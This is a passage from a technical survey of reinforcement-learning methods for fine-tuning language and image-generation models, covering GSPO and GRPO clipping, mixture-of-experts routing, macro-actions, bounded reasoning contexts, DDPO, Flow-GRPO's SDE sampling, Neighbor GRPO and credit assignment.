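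GSPO's narrow clipping range applies to the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. For 500 tokens, a limit of 1.0004 on that mean corresponds to $1.0004^{500}\approx1.22$ on their product, which is close to the usual PPO limit. For 10,000 tokens it corresponds to about 55, so the rule allows more total change in longer answers. A single token can push an answer over the limit. If one token in 500 becomes 1.25 times as likely and the rest stay the same, the geometric mean is about 1.00045, and GSPO clips all 500 tokens of a good answer. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives the general condition for this to happen. In a bad answer, where the usual rule has no upper cap, the same change in one token increases the weight of every token.

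GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learns faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that token-level gradients are noisy. Another explanation is that the clipping itself helps, by discarding whole answers whose probability has already risen or fallen enough. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a Qwen3 model of the same size. It compared two versions that clipped whole answers, only one of which multiplied the gradient by the importance ratio, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected with a clipping range as narrow as Qwen's, because an answer inside the range has a ratio between 0.9997 and 1.0004. Removing the ratio then changes almost nothing, which makes GSPO close to a plain policy gradient with a filter on whole answers.

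Liu and colleagues' CPGD experiments also suggest that clipping matters more than the ratios. In their runs, a plain policy gradient without ratios avoided the instability that made GRPO collapse. But without clipping, its answers shrank to trivial output, even though clipping affected only about 1% of the ratios. Liu and colleagues derive CPGD with the whole answer as the action but implement it token by token.

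### Mixture-of-experts models

The practical case for GSPO is strongest for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zheng and colleagues found that in a 48-layer model, a single update changed roughly 10% of the experts that processed the same answer. When a token goes to different experts, its probability, and therefore its ratio, can change sharply. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* that routing shifts make the ratios volatile and cause bursts of clipping, which consistently precede collapse.

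Qwen's earlier remedy was Routing Replay, which records the experts that the old model used for each token and makes the updated model use the same ones. GRPO needed Routing Replay to converge properly, but GSPO did not. Dropping replay saves memory and communication between processors. It also avoids a side effect that *PR2* (2026) describes, in which replay can keep gradients from reaching experts that the router would start to use after later updates.

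*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) explains GSPO's tolerance of expert switching by rewriting its ratio as the old model's perplexity divided by the new one's, where perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The paper argues that averaging dampens the outliers even if 10% of the tokens switch experts. But if 10% of the tokens became twice as likely and the others stayed the same, the ratio would be $2^{0.1}\approx1.07$, far outside Qwen's clipping range, so increases and decreases must also largely cancel. Zheng and colleagues rely on something like this when they argue that the model keeps its general language ability, so the likelihood of a whole answer doesn't fluctuate much.

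### Token ratios as an approximation

Five months after GSPO, the same team published a more favorable account of token ratios. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* derives its first-order approximation by writing each ratio as $1+\delta_i$, so that

$$\rho_{\text{seq}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\delta_i)\approx1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the $\delta_i$. The remaining terms have the same gradient as the sum of the token ratios. Token-level training therefore optimizes the reward of the whole answer, as long as the dropped terms are small.

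If each of 500 tokens has a probability ratio of 1.01, adding up the per-token changes approximates the ratio for the whole answer as 1 + 500 × 0.01 = 6, but the true ratio is 145. At 1.0001 per token, the approximation gives 1.05 and the true ratio is 1.0513. The approximation is therefore accurate only when the total change over the answer is small, which a limit of 1.2 on each token's ratio doesn't ensure.

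The approximation holds only if the model being trained stays close to the one that produced the samples, and the sampling and training software compute nearly the same probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, a change in which experts are used can violate both conditions, which explains why Routing Replay helps.

The team tested this account by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 math problems, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. With one update per batch, a plain token-level policy gradient with ratio correction was the most stable method and scored best. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it had both clipping and Routing Replay. Recomputing the replayed experts in the training software worked better with two updates per batch, while copying them from the sampling software worked better with four or eight.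 Once the runs were stable, fresh and reused samples led to similar peak scores.

Replay can stabilize training, but it computes a token's probability with experts that the current router might not select, so training adjusts a slightly different model from the one that will later generate answers. Replay brought no improvement when training made only one update per batch.

These results weaken the earlier claim that GRPO's objective is "ill-posed", since a token objective works when the samples are fresh enough. But they don't show that tokens are a better unit than whole answers, because the team clipped individual tokens throughout and left clipping by whole answer for future work.

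### Macro-actions

A ratio can also cover a few tokens. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive tokens into **macro-actions**, an older reinforcement-learning term for a series of basic actions treated as one decision. The model still writes one token at a time, and only the update changes. Each macro-action has one advantage and one ratio, which is the plain product of its token ratios. If each macro-action is one token long, the method is ordinary token-level PPO, and if a single macro-action covers the whole answer, it is the one-step framing.

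The table applies the different units to the earlier example, a 500-token answer that has a positive advantage and whose tokens have each become 1% more likely.

| Unit of the ratio | Ratios per answer | Each ratio | Upper limit | Clipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 500 | 1.01 | 1.2 | No |
| Five-token macro-action | 100 | 1.05 | 1.2 | No |
| 50-token macro-action | 10 | 1.64 | 1.2 | Yes |
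| Whole answer, full product | 1 | 145 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Whole answer, GSPO | 1 | 1.01 | 1.0004 | Yes |

Chai and colleagues mostly used segments of five tokens, but also tried random lengths and boundaries set by a grammatical parser or by perplexity. All beat token-level PPO at summarizing Reddit posts. With five-token segments, the reward-model score rose from 0.84 to 1.41 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 1.90 to 2.47 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model needed 1,700 updates to match token-level PPO's result after 3,700. Human judges preferred its summaries 74% of the time, though they compared only 50 pairs.

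On other tasks, scores rose by about 18% in dialogue but hardly at all in question answering, where the smaller model went from −0.62 to −0.60. On a programming benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.5% of problems at the first attempt, up from 7.0%.

Chai and colleagues attribute the gains to the shorter distance between actions and reward. This distance matters because their PPO learns to predict the reward and, when it computes advantages, counts an error in the final prediction 5% less for each action further back. In a 35-token summary, about the average length in their data, the first token receives $0.95^{34}\approx17\%$ of that error, while the first of seven macro-actions receives $0.95^{6}\approx74\%$. A token-level run with a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95 would give the first token about 71%, so comparing against such a run would help show how much of the gain comes from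 the macro-actions themselves.

The best action length depends on the task and the judge. For summaries, treating the whole answer as one action gave the highest reward-model score, but five-token macro-actions did best when GPT-4 was the judge. In dialogue, ten-token macro-actions did best. The good result for whole summaries probably doesn't carry over to long reasoning, because a product of 35 ratios is manageable but a product of thousands is not. Action length alone can't explain that result either, because RLOO also treats the whole answer as one action, but without a learned prediction of the reward, and it scored 0.81 in a comparison where token-level PPO scored 0.83.

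### Separate units for ratios and advantages

The ratio and the advantage can be defined over different units. Zheng and colleagues define GSPO-token, a variant of GSPO in which every token gets the whole answer's ratio but can have its own advantage. When all the advantages in an answer are equal, the variant is numerically identical to GSPO. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, builds on GSPO and includes this variant.

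*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns an advantage to each segment of an answer. At each boundary between segments, the method samples several continuations and measures the fraction that reach a correct answer. A segment's advantage is the change in this fraction from its start to its end. If 3 of 9 continuations sampled before a segment succeed and 6 of 9 sampled after it do, the segment gets an advantage of +1/3, even if the original answer later goes wrong.

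A segment can end mid-sentence. For short answers, Guo and colleagues end a segment after a set number of low-probability tokens, because the chance of success is more likely to change where the next token was uncertain. They can also restrict the update to those tokens. This version scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. Long reasoning needs many more continuations, so a second version arranges the samples in a tree, which produces the estimates with much less computation. It scored 7 to 11 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 within context limits of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The extra sampling gives the method information that GRPO lacks, so these results don't isolate the effect of treating segments as actions.

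Several methods from 2026 combine units. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) mixes token and whole-answer ratios. It objects that GSPO's single ratio hides which tokens deserve credit, and that GSPO often needs such tight clipping that learning slows down. The point about credit seems partly misplaced, because GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Its token ratios measure only how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, not whether the token helped. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats an entire chain of reasoning as one unit, so it divides the chain into segments by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

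### The whole prefix as the state

In all these methods the state is the whole prefix, meaning the prompt and every token so far. This makes the decision process a tree with the prompt as its root. Every token starts a new branch, and branches never meet again because different histories are different states. If one draft reaches "x = 4" by algebra and another by guessing, they remain separate states even if the rest of the problem is the same for both.

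In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and what a learner finds out about that position applies to all of them. Different text sequences don't lead to a shared state in this way, so what a model learns from one applies to another only if the network generalizes.

The state also keeps growing. After 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the model uses all 20,000 to choose the next one. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

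### A bounded state

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) limits how much text the state can contain. Its training environment, Delethink, divides the reasoning into chunks. The model first writes up to 8,000 tokens. The environment then deletes everything except the prompt, the first 100 tokens, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000. The model can then write 4,000 more before the next deletion. In five chunks it can produce 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens, while its context never holds much more than 8,000 of them.

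Only the transition rule changes, and it doesn't contain the model's parameters, so the policy gradient keeps its form. Each token's probability is computed from the text still visible at that point, and all chunks share the advantage of the complete answer. In principle, different histories can now lead to the same state if they leave the same text visible. With 4,000 retained tokens this will practically never happen, so the benefit is the reduced computation.

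Grouping tokens into larger actions doesn't change the probability of any answer, but bounding the state by deleting text does, because it changes what the model reads. The same parameters then define a different distribution over answers, with a different expected reward.

In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on three math competitions after training with Delethink than after ordinary training, with both methods allowing 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Ordinary training with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the additional reasoning helped even though the model never had all of it in context at once. The bounded state also let the Delethink model keep gaining accuracy at test time with up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinarily trained model leveled off around its training limit.

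Whether Delethink saves computation depends on how long the reasoning is. It processes the retained tokens again at the start of each chunk, so below about 30,000 tokens it needs slightly more computation than ordinary training. It was still faster at 24,000 tokens, taking 215 seconds per training step instead of 248.5, because shorter contexts leave memory for generating more answers in parallel. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on a single H100 processor would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 months without it.

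In return, the model has to write down whatever it will need later, close enough to the end of each chunk that it isn't deleted. Training rewards only a correct final answer, so it reinforces useful notes only when they lead to one.

Existing reasoning models already do much of this. Without any Delethink training, the R1-Distill models recovered most of their usual accuracy. With 8,000-token chunks, it made almost no difference whether they retained 1,000 or 7,000 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model benefited from retaining more, perhaps because its developers had trained it on much longer contexts.

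Crossword puzzles are harder for this method, since the model has to retain the words it has already found. Two larger models, also without Delethink training, solved 7×7 puzzles about as well as they did with the full text but did worse on 14×14 ones. Chunks can also be too short. With 2,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget. Training at that size improved on the untrained model but never matched training with 4,000- or 8,000-token chunks.

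Delethink keeps the most recent text, whether or not it is the most useful. An earlier method, InftyThink, instead uses prepared examples to teach the model to summarize its reasoning at intervals and continue from the summary. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains the same behavior with reinforcement learning, so the reward can also shape what goes into the summary.

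## How is denoising turned into a sequence of decisions?

A language model can compute the probability of a token, a segment or a whole answer, so any of them can serve as the action. Diffusion models offer less choice, because only the single denoising steps have a density that is easy to compute. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian, with the log-probability

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

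The constant doesn't contain $\theta$, because the sampler fixes $\sigma_t$. Raising this log-probability moves the predicted mean toward the image the sampler drew, and lowering it moves the mean away.

### The DDPO mapping

Black and colleagues built an algorithm on this, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). It uses the same many-step framing as the red bicycle example, and the table gives the full mapping:

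| Part of the MDP | In the denoising process |
|---|---|
| State | $(c,t,x_t)$: prompt, step counter, noisy image |
| Action | $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ |
| Start | A training prompt, $t=T$, and $x_T$ drawn from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ |
| Transition | To $(c,t-1,x_{t-1})$, with certainty |
| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ for the action that produces $x_0$, otherwise 0 |

The initial noise is part of the starting state, so training doesn't change how the sampler draws it. The final reward multiplies the gradient of every step.

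One version of DDPO uses this basic policy gradient and makes one update per batch. A second version adds an importance ratio for each denoising step, clips it as PPO does, and makes four updates per batch. Its clipping range is 0.0001, far narrower than usual in reinforcement learning.

The mean in the log-probability has to be the one the sampler uses. Image models usually use classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it to strengthen the prompt's influence. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance fell quickly after the first round. They therefore trained the guided combination, with a fixed weight.

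### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression, the comparison method in the experiments, is the one-step method that weights the ordinary denoising loss of each generated image by the image's reward. One version makes the weight proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it affects the weight. The other trains only on the tenth of the images with the highest rewards.

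Training on an exact log-likelihood with exponential weights approximately maximizes expected reward while keeping the policy close to the one that produced the samples. This justification for the weights doesn't carry over to the denoising loss, which is only a bound on the log-likelihood.

The two methods also treat low-reward images differently. A weight of $e^{\lambda r}$ is always positive, so training pushes the model slightly toward even its worst images. DDPO subtracts each prompt's average reward, so below-average images get negative weights and training pushes the model away from them.

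### The 2023 comparison

Black and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. One reward favored images with small JPEG file sizes, and another favored images with large ones. Both used 398 kinds of animal as prompts. A third reward was the output of an aesthetics predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, with 45 common animals as prompts.

For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards than either form of reward-weighted regression on all three tasks. The two weighting schemes performed about equally. DDPO performed slightly better with importance ratios than without them, probably because that version made more updates.

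DDPO trained on fresher data, however, because it collected 256 images per round while reward-weighted regression collected 10,000. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by giving reward-weighted regression smaller rounds. Its results improved up to a point and then got worse, and it never matched DDPO.

Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's lead over reward-weighted regression to its many-step framing. That is plausible, but DDPO also uses a different loss and gives bad images negative weights. Liu and colleagues later found that reward-weighted regression did not improve flow models over time, while fine-tuning on only the best image of each group did. Both methods ignore the individual denoising steps, so some of reward-weighted regression's weakness seems to come from its weights.

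Black and colleagues also trained DDPO to make images match their prompts, without comparing it to another method. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model never succeeded at some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". It could improve on these only through what it learned from other prompts, since a prompt that always fails gives no reward signal of its own.

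### DPOK and its KL penalty

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, arrived at the same decision process independently and added a KL penalty. They wanted to penalize changes in the distribution of finished images, but that divergence is intractable for the same reason as the density. They penalize an upper bound instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big].$$

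The right side is the divergence between the two models' complete denoising paths, which start from the same noise distribution. Ignoring the intermediate images can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the left side can't be larger. Each term on the right compares two Gaussians and is easy to compute. For efficiency, the algorithm leaves out the part of the exact gradient that accounts for how the parameters affect which noisy images $x_t$ occur.

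Fan and colleagues mostly trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each prompt, with rewards from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. With 20,000 images per prompt, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning, and eight human raters preferred its images. Training a single model on 183 varied prompts raised its average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 without lowering its aesthetic score. Without the KL penalty, a model trained on "A green colored rabbit" could produce oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes.

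Black and colleagues trained one DDPO model on DPOK's four main prompts without a KL penalty, and it beat DPOK's published scores on all four. They used their own settings, so this doesn't show that the penalty is unnecessary. On one of the prompts, their model's aesthetic score started to drop within 25,000 scored images.

### Why a flow model has no actions to score

Most newer image generators are flow models, which sample by solving an ODE. Each step is deterministic, so there is no distribution over actions. If the parameters change slightly, the next image moves to a slightly different point, to which the old model gave no probability, so the importance ratio is undefined.

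A flow assigns a density to the finished image, and in principle one can compute it by tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses space along the way. This requires the divergence of the velocity field, which takes a lot of compute to estimate for a large network.

*Flow-GRPO*, the method of Liu and colleagues, switches to SDE sampling instead. The drift that keeps the distribution of $x_t$ unchanged comes from a short derivation. Write $s=t/T$ for the noise level, which is the share of $x_T$ in $x_t$, and $h$ for the amount by which one step lowers it. Let $p_s$ be the density of $x_t$ at noise level $s$. As the ODE sampler lowers the noise, it moves probability along the velocity field $v$ without creating or destroying any:

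$$-\partial_s p_s=\nabla\cdot(v\,p_s).$$

For a sampler with drift $b$ and fresh noise of strength $\sigma_s$, the density follows the Fokker-Planck equation,

$$-\partial_s p_s=-\nabla\cdot(b\,p_s)+\tfrac{\sigma_s^2}{2}\nabla^2p_s .$$

Since $\nabla^2p_s=\nabla\cdot(p_s\nabla\log p_s)$, the two right-hand sides are equal if

$$b=-v+\tfrac{\sigma_s^2}{2}\nabla\log p_s .$$

The fresh noise spreads the samples out, and the added drift pulls them back toward denser regions at a rate that exactly cancels the spreading.

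The gradient $\nabla\log p_s$ doesn't require a second network. For a given clean image, $x_t$ is Gaussian with mean $(1-s)\,x_0$ and standard deviation $s$, from which it follows that $\nabla\log p_s(x_t)=-\mathbb E[x_T\mid x_t]/s$. The network already predicts the velocity $x_T-x_0$, so $\hat x_T=x_t+(1-s)\,v_\theta$ is its estimate of the noise. A finite step of the new sampler is then

$$x_{t-1}=x_t-h\,v_\theta-\frac{\sigma_s^2h}{2s}\,\hat x_T+\sigma_s\sqrt h\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

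This is a Gaussian draw with variance $\sigma_s^2h$, so the DDPO mapping applies again.

For a one-pixel image with value 0.6 at noise level 0.5, a predicted velocity of 0.4, a step of 0.1 and $\sigma_s=0.7$, the ODE sampler moves to 0.56. The SDE sampler estimates the noise as 0.8 and subtracts 0.039 from the ODE result to get a mean of 0.521. It then draws the next value from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation 0.221, which gives the policy gradient different draws to compare.

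### The noise level

Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_s=a\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$, which adds more noise early in sampling than late. The constant $a$ controls the overall amount. At $a=0.1$, the model explored too little and its reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but values up to 1.0 brought no further gain. With much more noise, the images became so poor that they earned no reward and training failed.

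*PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that $a$ controls how much extra denoising the network must do, because the added drift has to remove as much noise as the random draw puts in. With this schedule, the extra denoising is $a^2/2$ times the ordinary amount at every step, or about a quarter for $a=0.7$. A larger $a$ therefore increases the effect of any errors in the network's predictions. The "memoryless" schedule, which matters for the target of a KL penalty, has the same form with $a=\sqrt2$.

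### Flow-GRPO's results

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Training raised accuracy from 63% to 95%, while GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored 84%. Training used groups of 24 images, 10 sampling steps, $a=0.7$ and 24 A800 processors.

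The reward came from the benchmark's own checker, so the model may have learned some of the checker's peculiarities. But the gain carried over to other prompts. After training on 60 kinds of object, accuracy on 20 unseen kinds rose from 64% to 90%. After training with two to four objects per image, accuracy with five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. The model also improved in six of the seven categories of a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++.

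GenEval accuracy was 95% with or without the KL penalty, but the penalty largely preserved image quality. A separate measure of quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it.

The conversion soon became standard. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) applies it to a model that removes noise from speech recordings, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) starts from the same decision process and switch from ODE to SDE.

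### The cost of training every step

The trainer has to store the noisy images along each trajectory and run the network forward and backward at each one. A group of 24 images with 10 steps each requires 240 such passes for one prompt. Fan and colleagues rejected an alternative, differentiating the reward through the whole sampling chain, because it needs much more memory and can be numerically unstable.

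Using fewer denoising steps speeds up training. When Liu and colleagues cut the number from 40 to 10, training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward. Cutting it further to five brought no consistent gain.

Another way to reduce computation is to add noise at only some of the steps. *FlowSE-GRPO* samples a window of early steps with the SDE, trains only on those, and uses the ODE for the rest. *E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 16-step model learned better from its first eight steps than from all 16. Noise in the late steps changed the images so little that the reward model could hardly distinguish them. A related problem is that one final score has to serve for all steps. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses this by giving each step its own reward.

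The SDE also limits the choice of sampler. The Gaussian step above is a first-order approximation, while faster ODE samplers, such as DPM-Solver++, use higher-order approximations that stay accurate with few steps. Some of them also reuse predictions from earlier steps, which the state $(c,t,x_t)$ doesn't contain.

### Too much noise

The SDE keeps the distribution of $x_t$ only in the limit of very small steps. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, worked out the error for larger ones. After a step from $s$ to $s-h$, the image should contain noise of size $s-h$. It actually contains

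$$\sqrt{\Big(s-h-\frac{\sigma_s^2h}{2s}\Big)^2+\sigma_s^2h}\;>\;s-h .$$

With $a=0.7$ and ten equal steps, a step from noise level 0.5 leaves noise of 0.415 instead of 0.400. With 40 steps, it leaves 0.4758 instead of 0.4750. The error is larger at the last step, which should leave no noise but leaves about 0.08 when there are ten steps.

The reward model scores these noisy images. Liu and colleagues noticed visible flaws in their 10-step samples but considered them harmless, since GRPO only compares images within a group. Wang and Yu argue that the noise distorts those comparisons. Their results suggest that the effect depends on the reward. A sampler without the excess noise led to higher final scores when the reward was aesthetic quality or human preference. When the reward came from a detector that checked the image's content, the sampler sped up training but final scores were similar,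 which makes sense if the detector can still count objects in a grainy image.

Wang and Yu's sampler first estimates the clean image, $\hat x_0=x_t-s\,v_\theta$, and the noise, $\hat x_T$. It then blends them again at the new noise level $s'=s-h$, replacing part of the estimated noise with fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1}=(1-s')\,\hat x_0+s'\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\,\hat x_T+s'\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\,\epsilon .$$

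Because $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, the total noise has the right size for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. For training, Wang and Yu also drop the denominator from the Gaussian log-probability to avoid dividing by very small numbers in the last step. Dropping it leaves a squared distance that is no longer the sampler's log-probability, which loses some of the exactness that motivated the many-step framing.

Zou and colleagues point out that the right amount of noise doesn't guarantee the right distribution of images. Suppose $x_t$ is so noisy that the finished picture could be a cat or a dog. The estimate $\hat x_0$ is then an average of the two, and rebuilding the image from that average removes variety that the true distribution has. Their own sampler treats $\hat x_0$ as constant during each step only to solve the SDE exactly over that step. It matched earlier samplers' best results on the rewards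 used in training in 13% to 53% less time.

### Training on one sampler and deploying another

Developers usually train with SDE sampling because it provides exploration, then generate with ODE sampling because it gives better images in fewer steps. The two should give the same distribution of images for the original model, but this isn't guaranteed after fine-tuning. The derivation above assumed that the network's velocity also gives the correct $\nabla\log p_s$. Fine-tuning changes the velocity to raise the reward of images from the SDE sampler, without requiring that this assumption still hold.

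Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, fine-tuned a diffusion model with DDPO on ImageReward, starting from a score of 0.32, and compared its results under SDE and ODE sampling. With the standard amount of noise, the trained model scored 0.92 with SDE sampling and 0.84 with ODE sampling. With 1.2 times that noise, the scores were 1.03 and 0.92. Assuming both samplers started from 0.32, ODE sampling kept about 85% of the SDE gain in each case, and 76% at 1.5 times the standard noise.

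Sheng and colleagues also prove that the gap is small in some simple cases, such as one-dimensional Gaussian data with a quadratic reward. For general networks, their bound grows with the square of the noise at high noise levels and contains constants that are hard to know for a real model. The measurements are therefore better evidence, and they suggest a moderate loss.

### Neighbor GRPO

*Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the SDE. Its starting point is that the Gaussian log-probability is a negative squared distance, so an update moves the predicted mean toward an image with a positive advantage and away from one with a negative advantage. The random draws therefore serve only as nearby points to move toward or away from, and an ODE sampler can provide such points too.

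For each prompt, the method draws one initial noise $\epsilon^*$ and makes $G$ variations of it,

$$x_T^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\epsilon^*+\kappa\,\delta^{(i)},\qquad\delta^{(i)}\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much they differ. Ordinary ODE sampling turns each one into an image. At each training step, one of the trajectories serves as the anchor. The method recomputes the anchor's position $x_t^{(\theta)}$ with the current parameters and defines a probability for each trajectory in the group:

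$$\pi_\theta(i)=\frac{\exp\big(-\|x_t^{(i)}-x_t^{(\theta)}\|^2\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{G}\exp\big(-\|x_t^{(k)}-x_t^{(\theta)}\|^2\big)}.$$

If three trajectories have squared distances of 0, 0.25 and 1 from the anchor, their probabilities are 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. GRPO's ratio, clipping and advantage then apply as usual. Raising the probability of a good trajectory moves the anchor toward it.

This "policy" exists only in the training formula. The sampler never jumps from one trajectory to another, and $\pi_\theta(i)$ is not the probability with which it produced image $i$, so the usual proof that a policy gradient follows the gradient of the expected reward doesn't apply directly. He and colleagues argue that very short jumps would leave the distribution of $x_t$ unchanged, but the formula above omits the parameter that would make the jumps short. He and colleagues also generate images with DPM-Solver++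 but recompute the anchor with a simpler first-order step, so the ratio can differ from 1 even before the first update.

The method works well in practice. He and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a large flow model, and compared it with published versions trained with DanceGRPO, which uses the SDE throughout, and MixGRPO, which mixes SDE and ODE steps. MixGRPO-Flash is a faster variant of MixGRPO. All the methods used HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences, as a training reward, some alongside other rewards. None used UnifiedReward for training.

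| Method | Sampling steps | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.310 | 3.211 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.371 | 3.156 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.366 | 3.257 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 8 | 129 | 0.343 | 3.148 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 142 | 0.359 | 3.262 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 45 | 0.366 | 3.334 |

In a study with 46 participants, Neighbor GRPO's images won 72% and 61% of the comparisons with the two baselines.

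ODE sampling accounts for only part of the higher speed. The 25-step version also updates just four steps per image, compared with 14 for DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, and an SDE method could update fewer steps too. The fairest comparison is between the two 8-step rows, because MixGRPO-Flash and Neighbor GRPO both update four steps per trajectory they train on. MixGRPO-Flash trains on all 12 trajectories in a group, while Neighbor GRPO needs only four anchors because each anchor's update uses the rewards of the whole group. Methods that train on the forward process don't need probabilities for denoising steps at all.

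## Which tokens or denoising steps get the credit for a reward?

Splitting an output into many actions lets an algorithm give each action its own advantage, but the algorithm still has to estimate those advantages, and the most common ones don't. GRPO credits all tokens of an answer equally, and Flow-GRPO does the same with the denoising steps of an image. Newer methods such as *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) try to remove this limitation.

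### Uniform credit

Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps and currently succeeds half the time. In one attempt, the first step contains a slip that lowers the chance of success to 0.2. The model then starts a check, corrects the slip and gives the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. Uniform credit is the reward minus the average reward of 0.5. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which doubles every entry.)

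| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Uniform credit | Change in chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes a slip | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2. Starts a check | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3. Corrects the slip | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 4. Gives the answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Uniform credit rewards the mistake as much as the correction. The changes in the last column add up to 0.5, the reward minus the initial chance of success. *OPPO* (2026) treats this sum as the total credit that a training method must divide among the tokens, and GRPO divides it evenly.

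*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* lists rewarding corrected mistakes as one of Flow-GRPO's two basic problems. Uniform credit does reward a corrected mistake in a single sample, but it doesn't reward the mistake on average. After the slip, only two attempts in ten succeed, so uniform credit gives the slip +0.5 twice and −0.5 eight times, which averages to −0.3, the same as in the last column.

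The problem with uniform credit is therefore noise. About seven attempts must contain this slip before their average credit is two standard errors below zero, and a model rarely writes the same opening seven times. Steps that make no difference also receive +0.5 or −0.5 each time, and these errors cancel only over many samples. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that most reasoning steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, hardly changed the chance of a correct answer.

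### Value functions

The chance of success in the example is the **value** of a state, the expected final reward if the current model continues from there. For text with one final reward, a token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. For the last token, the advantage is the reward minus the value before it.

PPO's value network is usually a copy of the language model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the one that predicts tokens. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, then turns the predictions $\hat V$ into advantages. Without discounting, it computes the error of each one-step prediction and adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

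$$\delta_k=r_k+\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat V(s_k),\qquad \hat A_k=\sum_{j=0}^{H-k}\lambda^j\,\delta_{k+j}.$$

The value of a finished answer is zero here. With $\lambda=0$ and correct values, GAE gives the last column of the table. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $\hat V(s_k)$. The four steps then get +0.5, +0.8, +0.6 and +0.2, so the slip in the first step gets +0.5, the same as under uniform credit. At $\lambda=0.95$ it still gets +0.42.

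A high $\lambda$ instead reduces the bias that wrong predictions cause. At $\lambda=1$ the prediction acts only as a baseline, so a wrong prediction adds noise but doesn't change the average update. At $\lambda=0$ the credit depends entirely on the predictions, so any error in them can push training in the wrong direction.

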